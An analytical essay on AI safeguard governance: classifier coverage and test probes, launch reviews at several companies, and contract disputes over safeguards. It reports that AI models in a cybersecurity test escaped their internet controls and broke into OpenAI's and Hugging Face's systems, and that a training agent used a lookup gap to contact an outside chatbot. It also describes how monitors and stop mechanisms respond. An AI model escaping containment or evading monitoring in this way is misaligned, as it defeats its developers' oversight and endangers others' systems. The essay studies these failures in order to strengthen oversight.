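Coverage was zero on the human-feedback platforms, but a company-wide average could easily have hidden this. The platforms handled about 400,000 exchanges a day, so if Anthropic's models answered a billion a day in total (an invented figure), overall coverage would still have been 99.96%. The count of answered exchanges also has to come from a separate system, such as the one that records computing use. Otherwise, a flag that disables the classifier's logs would remove the same exchanges from both counts used to calculate coverage.

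Regular test requests would have caught the problem without a complete inventory. The company would send a request that the classifier should block and raise an alarm if the model answered. One miss proves little, because no classifier catches everything. But if a working classifier catches 95% of such requests and its misses are independent, it will miss all three requests in only one of every 8,000 sets of three. Three tests a day on the human-feedback platforms would very probably have exposed the gap on the first day.

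These test requests have to take the same route as real ones, from an ordinary contractor's account. Tests sent through Anthropic's public app could have passed every day for 11 months. After retraining Fable 5's classifier for biology, Anthropic checked that it responded to harmful content, but such a check also can't show whether every route to the model passes through the classifier.

Logging should also be independent of blocking. When some staff need unblocked answers, the system should still record what the classifier would have done. Anthropic already knew how to do this, because its shadow deployment in December 2025 scored a month of real traffic while the human-feedback gap was still open. A probe would add almost no computation.

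Independent logs also make an absence of flags informative. At the 0.05% rate measured in December, the classifier would have produced about 200 flags a day on the platforms' traffic. Contractors' conversations may differ from ordinary ones, but a day with no flags would have been a strong sign that something was wrong.

Anthropic has since begun building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It has also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms" of internal work by its frontier agents, but it would still need an inventory to know which forms are not monitored.

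## Do launch reviews and internal vetoes hold under pressure?

Even a safeguard that uses few resources and runs everywhere lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it. Many companies make that decision at a launch review, where staff responsible for safety face colleagues responsible for shipping. Several companies have weakened their checks. OpenAI squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into about a week in 2024, Meta began handing most of its product risk reviews to software in 2025, and Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause in 2026. Other checks have held, as when OpenAI twice stopped training its strongest models in 2026 and Microsoft delayed a Windows feature called Recall for ten months.

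### Why safety staff lose arguments

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations who worked on making AI fair and accountable. Fourteen worked alone, and 11 did the work as volunteers on top of their jobs. Their employers mostly acted after bad press. Some interviewees got attention in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, found out.

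For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them ethics workers at technology companies. The interviewees generally found product teams agreeable, but product managers controlled the time and money, and executives had nothing to gain by holding up a launch. Teams also tended to ask for an ethics review after training the model, when any serious change threatened the release date. Reviews at the design stage went much better.

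Safety staff also had to meet a higher standard of proof. One interviewee, a former intern at a company that depended on engagement, said his team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a feature alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence strong enough. Firms can put a date and a dollar figure on a delay, but usually not on the harm it prevents. OpenAI's testers had the same difficulty in April 2025, when they could only say that a model felt off.

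That intern had three bosses in three months. Reorganisations like this hurt safety staff more than most, because people without formal authority rely on knowing whom to persuade. Objecting can also be risky. Another interviewee had started his company's AI ethics work and left because he expected to be the one telling teams to cancel launches, with no protection if they resented it.

Both samples are small and self-selected. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. Product managers might remember the same advice as vague or out of proportion to the risk. Neither study measured how often companies followed that advice. Both also predate the formal safety frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI adopted in late 2023, which were supposed to give safety staff more than persuasion to rely on.

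### Drifting towards an accident

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) how a company can become dangerous without anyone deciding to take a large risk. He pictured an organisation working inside three boundaries. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, its staff can't cope with the workload if it crosses the second, and it has accidents if it crosses the third. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first boundary, and staff find easier ways to work to stay away from the second. Both tend to move the organisation towards the third.

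People notice the first two boundaries because budgets and tiredness are always visible. The accident boundary is hard to see until someone crosses it. Suppose a full launch review misses a serious fault in 1% of launches and a review half as long misses one in 2% (invented figures). A company that halves its reviews still has a 67% chance of getting through 20 launches without a serious miss, compared with 82% with full reviews. Most companies that shortened their reviews would therefore conclude that the change had been harmless.

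Having several layers of protection can make this worse, as it did in Uber's test cars, because losing one layer may have no visible effect. Rasmussen doubted that safety campaigns could restrain an organisation for long, since the pressure to save money and effort returns when the campaign ends. He preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and teach people how to work near it.

His model comes from studying accidents in industries such as shipping and chemicals, so it doesn't show how many organisations drift for years and then correct themselves. It also fits some product vetoes better than others. Facebook's managers could see what they were giving up when they chose the weaker version of their news-feed change.

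### A week to test GPT-4o

In its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised to test for catastrophic risks before a release. According to The Washington Post (2024), safety staff felt pressed to finish these tests on GPT-4o in a single week to meet a May launch date, and OpenAI had sent out invitations to the launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

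The Wall Street Journal later reported that staff had nine days for testing and worked 20 hours a day, because executives wanted to launch before Google's developer conference. It also reported that an analysis after the release found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's published safety report rated the model marginally "medium" for persuasion, and the framework barred release only at "high". If that rating was right, longer testing would not have changed the decision. The evidence that the launch date shortened the testing is fairly strong, but it comes from insiders, and there is no evidence that the shorter testing let through a model the framework would have barred.

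Whether a shorter test makes a launch easier depends on who has to prove what. If n independent tests find no failures, the highest failure rate r that remains plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, comes from

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n

A thousand clean tests rule out a failure rate above about one in 333, and 10,000 rule out anything above one in 3,333. If a fault appears once in 2,000 tests, 10,000 tests would find it over 99% of the time, but 1,000 tests would find it only 39% of the time. If a model passes unless somebody finds a fault, cutting the tests from 10,000 to 1,000 therefore makes it much more likely to pass. If the company must instead show that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 clean tests, so the model can't pass with only 1,000.

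In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories tracked by its *Preparedness Framework*. It was the only category in which GPT-4o had scored above "low". OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the risks needed systemic or societal solutions. It still handles persuasion through its behaviour rules and its investigations of misuse. The explanation is reasonable for a framework about catastrophes, but the change means the framework would not block a model's release for manipulating or flattering users.

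### Meta's instant decisions

For years, people at Meta reviewed new features for risks to privacy, children and public information before release. In 2025 NPR obtained internal documents showing that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" from an AI system, with a list of the risks and how to address them. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met the requirements. People would still review some projects, including those with new risks, but no longer by default.

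Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it was auditing the automated decisions. The documents show that it was considering automation in areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Both accounts could be true, because a change to a teenager's settings page may be trivial. But it matters who decides that a change is trivial, and in most cases the software does, based on the product team's own answers.

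Automation could even improve the reviews. As an invented example, suppose Meta makes 10,000 changes a year, 200 of them carry a serious risk, and its hurried reviewers miss 30% of those, so 60 risky changes get through. If software cleared 9,000 of the changes, the reviewers would have ten times as long for each of the rest and might miss only 5% of the risky ones they saw.

| Risky changes the software wrongly clears | Missed by software | Missed by reviewers | Total that get through |
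|---|---|---|---|
| No software | – | 60 | 60 |
| 20% | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| 40% | 80 | 6 | 86 |

The new system is better in the second row and worse in the third, and optimistic answers to the questionnaire could make the difference between the two. Anthropic's cascade of classifiers also relies on a lightweight screen, but that screen is applied to the conversation itself, while Meta's is applied to a description written by people who want approval.

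Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that their evaluations don't reward them for acting like experts. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He also said that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-checking that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years in public policy at Facebook, said that a company wanting both speed and quality would have to use more AI, with people checking it.

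Krieger and Harbath agree that some automation makes sense. Meta could settle much of the argument by having people review a random sample of the automated approvals and publishing how many serious risks they find.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that no longer commits the company to pausing on its own. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone while competitors went ahead.

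Anthropic argued that if a careful developer pauses and others don't, the least careful ones set the pace. It also said that tests often can't establish whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and that some of the strongest protections would be hard for any company to provide alone. It replaced the promise with a commitment to publish regular risk reports and a list of its safety goals.

A pause by one company reduces the danger from its own models, but whether it reduces danger overall depends on how much danger is added when the company loses its lead. That is very hard to estimate, and Anthropic has a financial reason not to pause, because it would lose customers and revenue. A promise to pause only if rivals also pause is unlikely to take effect, because in a competitive market some company nearly always continues. But a promise that the company would have broken at the critical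 moment offered little protection anyway, and admitting that in advance is better than letting the public rely on it.

Anthropic's older policy already allowed the company to consider lowering its required safeguards if a rival had reached the same danger threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allows it to relax its safeguards after another developer releases a dangerous system without them, but sets more conditions. The change must not meaningfully add to the risk, and OpenAI must disclose it publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

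Four months after dropping the promise, Anthropic still accepted some commercial cost for safety when it released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. That was a much smaller sacrifice than a pause would have been.

### OpenAI's rule on behaviour

OpenAI strengthened one of its launch reviews after it had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. Until then, the tests that could block a release had mostly checked whether a model would help malicious users, while tests for faults such as deception served mainly to track progress. In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as formal reasons to block a launch, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". If necessary, it would base that decision on imperfect measures or testers' judgement.

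If applied honestly, that rule would probably have stopped the April release, because it lets an objection count before anyone can quantify it. It could also block good models, since testers sometimes dislike a change just because it is new. OpenAI said it would sometimes let volunteers try a model early and comment directly, which could help distinguish real faults from an unfamiliar tone.

The announcement does not name anyone who can block a launch, and it includes no promise to tell the public if someone senior overrules the testers. There also seems to be no public example of OpenAI holding back a popular model under this rule. OpenAI may have done so privately, or fixed the faults before the final decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rule works.

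### OpenAI's training pauses

The evidence about OpenAI's checks for dangerous capabilities is better, because in 2026 the company stopped work it badly wanted to continue. In July, models in a cybersecurity test escaped the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet.

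On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next flagship model, Astra, had "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. It paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The pause followed the framework, which requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as at release. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

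OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI put the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the compute being monitored, compared with the 1% or so that Anthropic's classifiers add for customers. The two systems do different work, but a product team would want to cut an overhead of 20%. OpenAI also acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

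Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, called OpenAI's pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing models that don't behave as intended, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The pause also slightly weakens Anthropic's argument, since OpenAI stopped without waiting for its rivals. But two weeks is short, and a company can manage a brief pause much more easily than the open-ended one Anthropic had once promised.

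The pauses also came after a break-in at another company, for which California later sued OpenAI. Models that attack their own developer's systems threaten the business directly, so the company had a commercial reason to pause as well as a safety one. A safeguard that protects only users and hurts the business would be a harder test.

### Three minutes to look, hours to stop

OpenAI's new safeguards soon faced a real emergency. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the job for two and a half hours. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable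 models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent blocks.

In August, OpenAI had said that staff were expected to pause an activity if it triggered an alarm about a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If that rule covered the September alarm, staff took about five times as long as it allowed. The length of the later shutdown suggests that the company took the incident seriously, but the people on duty seem to have hesitated or found the job hard to stop.

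OpenAI has since built a central "Control Room" that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher didn't write a stop function into the program. This should nearly eliminate the September delay if the cause was technical, but it would save little time if people spent most of the delay deciding what to do. OpenAI has also partly addressed slow decisions, because the system now pages security staff and automatically stops a job when it detects that a model has reached the internet.

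### Making developers prove that a model is safe

In September 2026 OpenAI also began to shift the burden of proof towards showing that a system is safe. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should be required to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough which other safety-critical industries require. If reviewers accept only positive evidence of safety, a rushed test counts against the launch. Under that rule, the intern's team at the engagement-driven company would not have had to prove that a feature did harm.

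OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour. Safety cases can become a formality if the people who write them want to launch and the reviewers lack the time or knowledge to find the flaws.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes three successive stages for a model: isolated research systems, use by staff, and public release. A safety review comes before each move to the next stage.

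| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by staff | The internet, company messages, source code and internal systems | Training in safe behaviour, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Many more users and tasks | Training in safe behaviour, classifiers and later investigation |

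Each review covers both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI says it may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is inadequate. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company reviews alerts from the staff stage before a public launch. This gives reviewers evidence from real work before the company has publicly committed to a date. But staff use models very differently from lonely teenagers or people in crisis, so the staff stage is a better test for dangerous agents than for flattery.

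### Microsoft's Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a leading feature of a new line of Windows computers due to go on sale four weeks later. Recall took a picture of the screen every few seconds so that users could search for anything they had seen. Security researchers soon showed that other software running on the computer could read the stored text, which might include passwords and private messages.

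On 7 June Microsoft said it would leave Recall off unless users turned it on, require them to prove their identity before searching, and add encryption. Six days later it withdrew the feature from the launch. Volunteer testers got the redesigned version in November, and Microsoft began the general release in April 2025. The new version kept its data in a protected part of the computer and was designed not to save passwords or card numbers, but journalists at Tom's Hardware still found card numbers in the test version's saved images.

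This decision was costly because Microsoft had to sell the new computers without one of their main attractions. But its internal reviews had not stopped it from announcing the original design, and outsiders forced the change. An embarrassing security failure in a heavily advertised product is also unusually easy for outsiders to demonstrate, whereas nobody could have shown the harm from OpenAI's suicide rules by releasing a small program.

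Seventeen days before unveiling Recall, Microsoft announced that it would tie part of its top executives' pay to progress on security, after serious breaches of its own systems. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. Engineers had presumably designed most of Recall by then, so its flaws show that a pay rule for top executives takes time to affect feature design, not that the rule failed.

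The financial penalty was also modest. At Nadella's request, Microsoft cut his cash bonus for that financial year by about $5.5 million because of the security failures. His total pay was still $79.1 million, about 6.5% less than it would have been without the cut. The loss of reputation may have mattered more to him.

### Who can say no

These gates differ most in how hard it is for someone in a hurry to get past them.

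| Gate | Who can stop a launch | Who can override a reviewer | Record and disclosure | Reviewers' pay and careers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, severe risks | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The same person, though the board can reverse the decision | OpenAI records the group's reasoning, and staff can request a summary | Leadership appoints members for one-year terms |
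| OpenAI, behaviour problems | The company names nobody | The company names nobody | No announced duty to disclose an override | No announced rule |
| Meta, automated reviews | Software sets conditions, and people review some projects | Product teams confirm that they have met the conditions | Meta audits the decisions itself | Meta judges product teams partly on speed |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Its leadership | Its leadership, with oversight from the board | It publishes regular risk reports | No known rule |
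| Microsoft, Recall | Senior executives | Senior executives | It announced the delays but no internal objections | Part of top executives' pay depends on security |

OpenAI's launch review rules are the most carefully written, but they still leave the advisory group weak. Under the 2025 framework, leadership can decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". A member who tries to block a popular launch also needs the same leadership's approval to serve another year. One advantage of this arrangement is that a single named person is responsible for the outcome. OpenAI must publicly explain why it released a model, but the framework does not clearly require it to disclose when its reviewers advised against the release.

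OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, makes it harder for the company to override safeguards quietly. OpenAI must write down why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. It may not release a model whose risks exceed the acceptable level, and it must publish material changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days. But the framework concerns severe risks, such as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths in one incident, so it probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that harms people one at a time over months.

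Companies have had to choose between three of the gates and something else they valued. In 2024, OpenAI kept GPT-4o's launch date and shortened testing to meet it. Microsoft postponed Recall's launch after outsiders had exposed the problem. OpenAI stopped valuable work under its research controls in August and September 2026, although it responded slowly in September. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause before any publicly known occasion required a pause. There are no known cases in which OpenAI's behaviour rule or Meta's automated reviews led either company to give up something valuable.

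Outside reviewers could strengthen launch reviews. In November OpenAI began placing assessors from four outside organisations inside the company to examine how its models behave and how well its safeguards and monitoring work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. An assessor whose career doesn't depend on OpenAI's managers can object more freely, though an organisation that hopes to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism.

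At a workshop Rakova and colleagues held with people interested in responsible AI, several groups wanted people at every level, from individual employees to the board, to have a veto that nobody could overrule. None of the five gates in the table offers one. The closest is OpenAI's automatic stop, which takes effect when a research model reaches the internet, before anyone can argue about the schedule. It works because reaching the internet is easy to define and detect. Excessive flattery is hard to define and detect, so a gate against it will depend on someone's judgement and on whether that person is secure enough to make an unpopular decision.

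## Can contracts keep safeguards in place?

A company can overrule its own reviewers, but a contract gives an outsider some power to object. A firm that supplies an AI model can require safeguards in products built on it, and a large customer can demand that safeguards be added or removed. In two disputes over safeguards, the customer could turn to other suppliers. In 2021 OpenAI forced the maker of the game AI Dungeon to filter its stories, and the maker later switched to a different main supplier. In 2026 the US Defense Department blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to lift two limits on Claude, and quickly signed deals with Anthropic's rivals.

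### OpenAI's break with Replika

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI sold access to its language model to other developers, including Replika, whose companion app boomed during the pandemic. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies, Steven Adler told Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

OpenAI's staff argued about Replika in memos and on Slack. Gretchen Krueger, who had sometimes gotten disturbing answers about suicide when she tested the model, thought it was risky to let Replika use it. Others said adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content". It is unclear whether OpenAI gave up a customer to enforce a safeguard or Replika chose to leave.

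Either way, the break changed little for Replika's users. The app still offered erotic role-play until early 2023, when its maker removed the feature and then restored it for existing users. OpenAI also became less committed to the ban. In October 2025, under pressure to make ChatGPT more popular, it announced that adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with the chatbot.

### AI Dungeon's rushed filter

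In AI Dungeon, a game from the Utah startup Latitude, players type what their character does and a language model writes what happens next. OpenAI promoted the game as a showcase for its technology. OpenAI required most customers to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content but exempted Latitude, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021).

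In April 2021 OpenAI said a new monitoring system had found AI Dungeon players generating stories about sex with children, and it told Latitude to act immediately. But according to AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude noticed such stories itself and approached OpenAI. Latitude says OpenAI then gave it a choice between building its own filter in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's, which also blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude writes that "the risk of getting shut down was real."

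Latitude built its own filter, but it worked badly. Players got warnings for mentioning an "8-year-old laptop". Software banned some people by mistake, and staff read private stories to check flagged content. The game could also reproduce unsafe material contained in Latitude's training data and OpenAI's underlying model, so some players lost their accounts over text they hadn't written.

The game's rating in Google's app store fell from as high as 4.8 to 2.6, according to Utah Business. A planned rival, NovelAI, attracted more than 6,000 people to its chat server within days, before it had a product to test. NovelAI was using GPT-Neo, a free model that OpenAI did not control. Many players said they accepted the ban on sexual content involving children but objected to the false positives and to strangers reading their stories.

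Latitude ended the manual reviews that August and later made AI21 Labs its main supplier. AI21 Labs' *How Latitude scaled production of their gaming worlds while reducing costs* (2022) attributes the switch to OpenAI's limits on violence, which made "quests, swords, and fights" difficult, and to the cost of running the game. This is an advertisement for AI21 Labs, so it probably exaggerates OpenAI's faults, but it shows that Latitude had a commercial reason to leave as well as a dispute over safeguards.

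A customer gains by leaving a strict supplier when

sales lost to the supplier's rule > cost of switching + sales lost to a worse model

In 2021 players considered GPT-3 a huge improvement on what came before, so the last term was large and OpenAI had a lot of power. That power didn't last. In December 2023 Latitude added Mixtral, a model that anyone could download. AI Dungeon's *AI Versions and Updates* noted that benchmarks ranked Mixtral level with or above GPT-3.5, then the model behind free ChatGPT.

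Some of OpenAI's safeguards stayed in place after Latitude switched suppliers. Latitude still bans sexual content involving children, a rule it says it agreed with from the start. For other material, the safety setting starts at "Safe" and players can change it, according to Latitude's *AI Dungeon Guidebook*. A supplier's rule therefore seems to survive a change of supplier if the customer agrees with it or if every alternative supplier has the same rule. OpenAI's broader limits on sex and violence met neither condition.

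### How the Pentagon came to blacklist Anthropic

In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI tools for national security, according to its AI office (CDAO, 2025). Anthropic's Claude was also running on classified networks through software from Palantir, a defence contractor. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

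In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. In the same memo, he told staff to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He justified this by the need for speed, a product requirement, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, reads the order as covering technical safeguards, such as a model's refusals, as well as contract terms.

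On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th. Hegseth then announced that he would designate it a supply chain risk, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. The formal determination followed on 3 March. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

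Hegseth had issued the designations under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

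On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business. On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted in late November that the full court would probably rehear the case, since it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

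Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The armed forces also had trouble giving up Claude. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command was still using it for the bombardment of Iran, including to identify targets. This continued use weakens the claim that Claude was too dangerous to keep, but it supports the court's worry about a sudden shutdown, because a failure does more damage when commanders rely on the system.

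### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement within hours of Hegseth's announcement. Altman said it reflected OpenAI's principles against domestic mass surveillance and for "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). These principles sound close to Anthropic's two limits, but the terms OpenAI has disclosed give the government much more say over how to interpret them.

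| | What Anthropic wanted | What OpenAI accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | An explicit ban on mass surveillance | A ban on "intentional" surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | An explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons | Limits tied to existing law and Pentagon policy |
| Who interprets the limits | Anthropic | Mostly the government |
| Technical control | Anthropic could enforce its limits | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud, with its own classifiers and monitoring |

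OpenAI added the surveillance wording on 2 March, after a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees. Under it, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons". Tillipman points out that, because of the word "intentionally", the ban might not cover information about Americans that the system produces as a by-product of another task. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This limit is clearer because it is much easier to tell which agency is using a system than what its staff intend.

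Technical controls may protect safeguards better than contract wording does. Under a standard federal contract, a supplier that thinks the government has broken the terms must usually keep working and seek money afterwards. The AI deals seem to use a more flexible type of agreement, in which a supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. A classifier, by contrast, can block a forbidden request immediately. But if it blocks something lawful, it conflicts with the "any lawful use" standard, and OpenAI has not published a term that settles which prevails. Altman told staff that he hoped good models would make the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". A safeguard that depends on the customer's patience is weak, particularly since Altman expected a rival, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

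The department tried to reduce refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document, released after a lawsuit, that calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. It is therefore uncertain what OpenAI signed, but OpenAI itself says the department proposed the clause.

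The February agreement also has a section called "System Oversight", which could show how much control OpenAI kept. The government blacked out the entire section, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The documents released so far for Google and xAI contain no such section, though the government has not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

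### Who should decide which lawful uses to allow?

The argument for "any lawful use" is partly about democratic accountability. Voters elect the president and Congress, who decide what the armed forces may do, and courts can intervene if the government breaks the law. If suppliers such as Anthropic, whose managers are unelected, could each add their own limits, the military's powers would depend on whose software it had bought, and a company could change those powers without asking anyone.

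This argument works better against Anthropic's limit on mass domestic surveillance than against its limit on autonomous weapons. The company opposes mass domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, and elected governments exist to settle questions of that kind. It objects to autonomous weapons on the grounds that AI is not yet reliable enough to use in them safely. A manufacturer usually knows more than its customer about how its product fails, and setting limits on that basis is not seen as a threat to democracy when, for example, an aircraft maker sets a maximum load.

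Congress had not ordered the change either. "Any lawful use" came from a memo by one cabinet member, whose department is usually the first to decide what counts as lawful. Tillipman argues that Congress and the courts should settle these questions, because contracts bind only the parties that sign them and officials can renegotiate them in private.

The democratic argument also doesn't justify everything Hegseth did. It gives the government a good reason to buy from someone else, but not to damage a company's other business. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. Anthropic warned the appeals court that the court's decision would expose other US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Suppliers that have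 watched this dispute may drop safeguards before the government asks them to.

### Purchasing rules for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, proposed in March 2026 to extend the "any lawful" standard to civilian purchases. Its draft clause would have stopped AI systems from refusing work because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". Most safeguards in a chatbot are discretionary, since no law requires them. If a biology classifier blocked a harmless question from a public health agency, its maker could have been in breach of contract. The clause would have helped the agency, but it would also have given the vendor a reason to loosen the classifier instead of making it more accurate.

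Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of a revised draft of GSA's AI clause, including its "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. GSA made some of the changes that industry had requested and brought the clause into effect on 19 October, according to Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. The clause took effect before formal rulemaking, so its terms may change again, and the seven weeks since then are too short to show how agencies will enforce them.

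Older federal guidance is more useful to a buyer who wants to keep a safeguard. In its 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, the White House budget office tells agencies to write contracts that let them monitor and evaluate a system's performance and risks. It also encourages them to require notice before a vendor adds new AI features. But a vendor that raised a classifier's threshold could reasonably claim it had nothing to report, because the change adds no feature. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

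The EU's model contractual clauses for AI, which the European Commission's procurement network updated in 2025, are voluntary terms that public buyers can attach to a contract. The version for high-risk systems covers risk management, human oversight, record-keeping and audits. An audit can reveal a weakened safeguard, but only if the buyer knows when to order one. There seems to be no public case of a buyer using the clauses to make a vendor restore a safeguard.

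### App stores, insurers and certificates

Apple and Google can remove an app from most of the world's phones, which gives them more power over a small developer than almost any customer has. Apple's rules require apps with user-generated content to include a "method for filtering objectionable material", and Apple reviews each new version. But a chatbot's safeguards usually run on the developer's own servers, where the developer can switch off a classifier without submitting anything for review.

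App stores enforce their rules, but not consistently. In November 2018 Apple removed the social network Tumblr after child abuse images appeared on it, and within weeks Tumblr announced a ban on adult content. But in January 2026 people could still download Grok while it was altering photos to undress the people in them. It is much harder to decide to remove a powerful company's app than a small one.

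Insurers could make cover depend on safeguards, as they do with sprinklers in warehouses. So far many have found it easier not to cover the risk. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover. An insurer that uses one has no reason to test a safeguard or ask whether it has changed, because the insurer won't pay if the safeguard fails. The company then has to pay for more of the harm itself, which gives it a reason to be careful, but a startup with little money may go bankrupt before it can compensate anyone.

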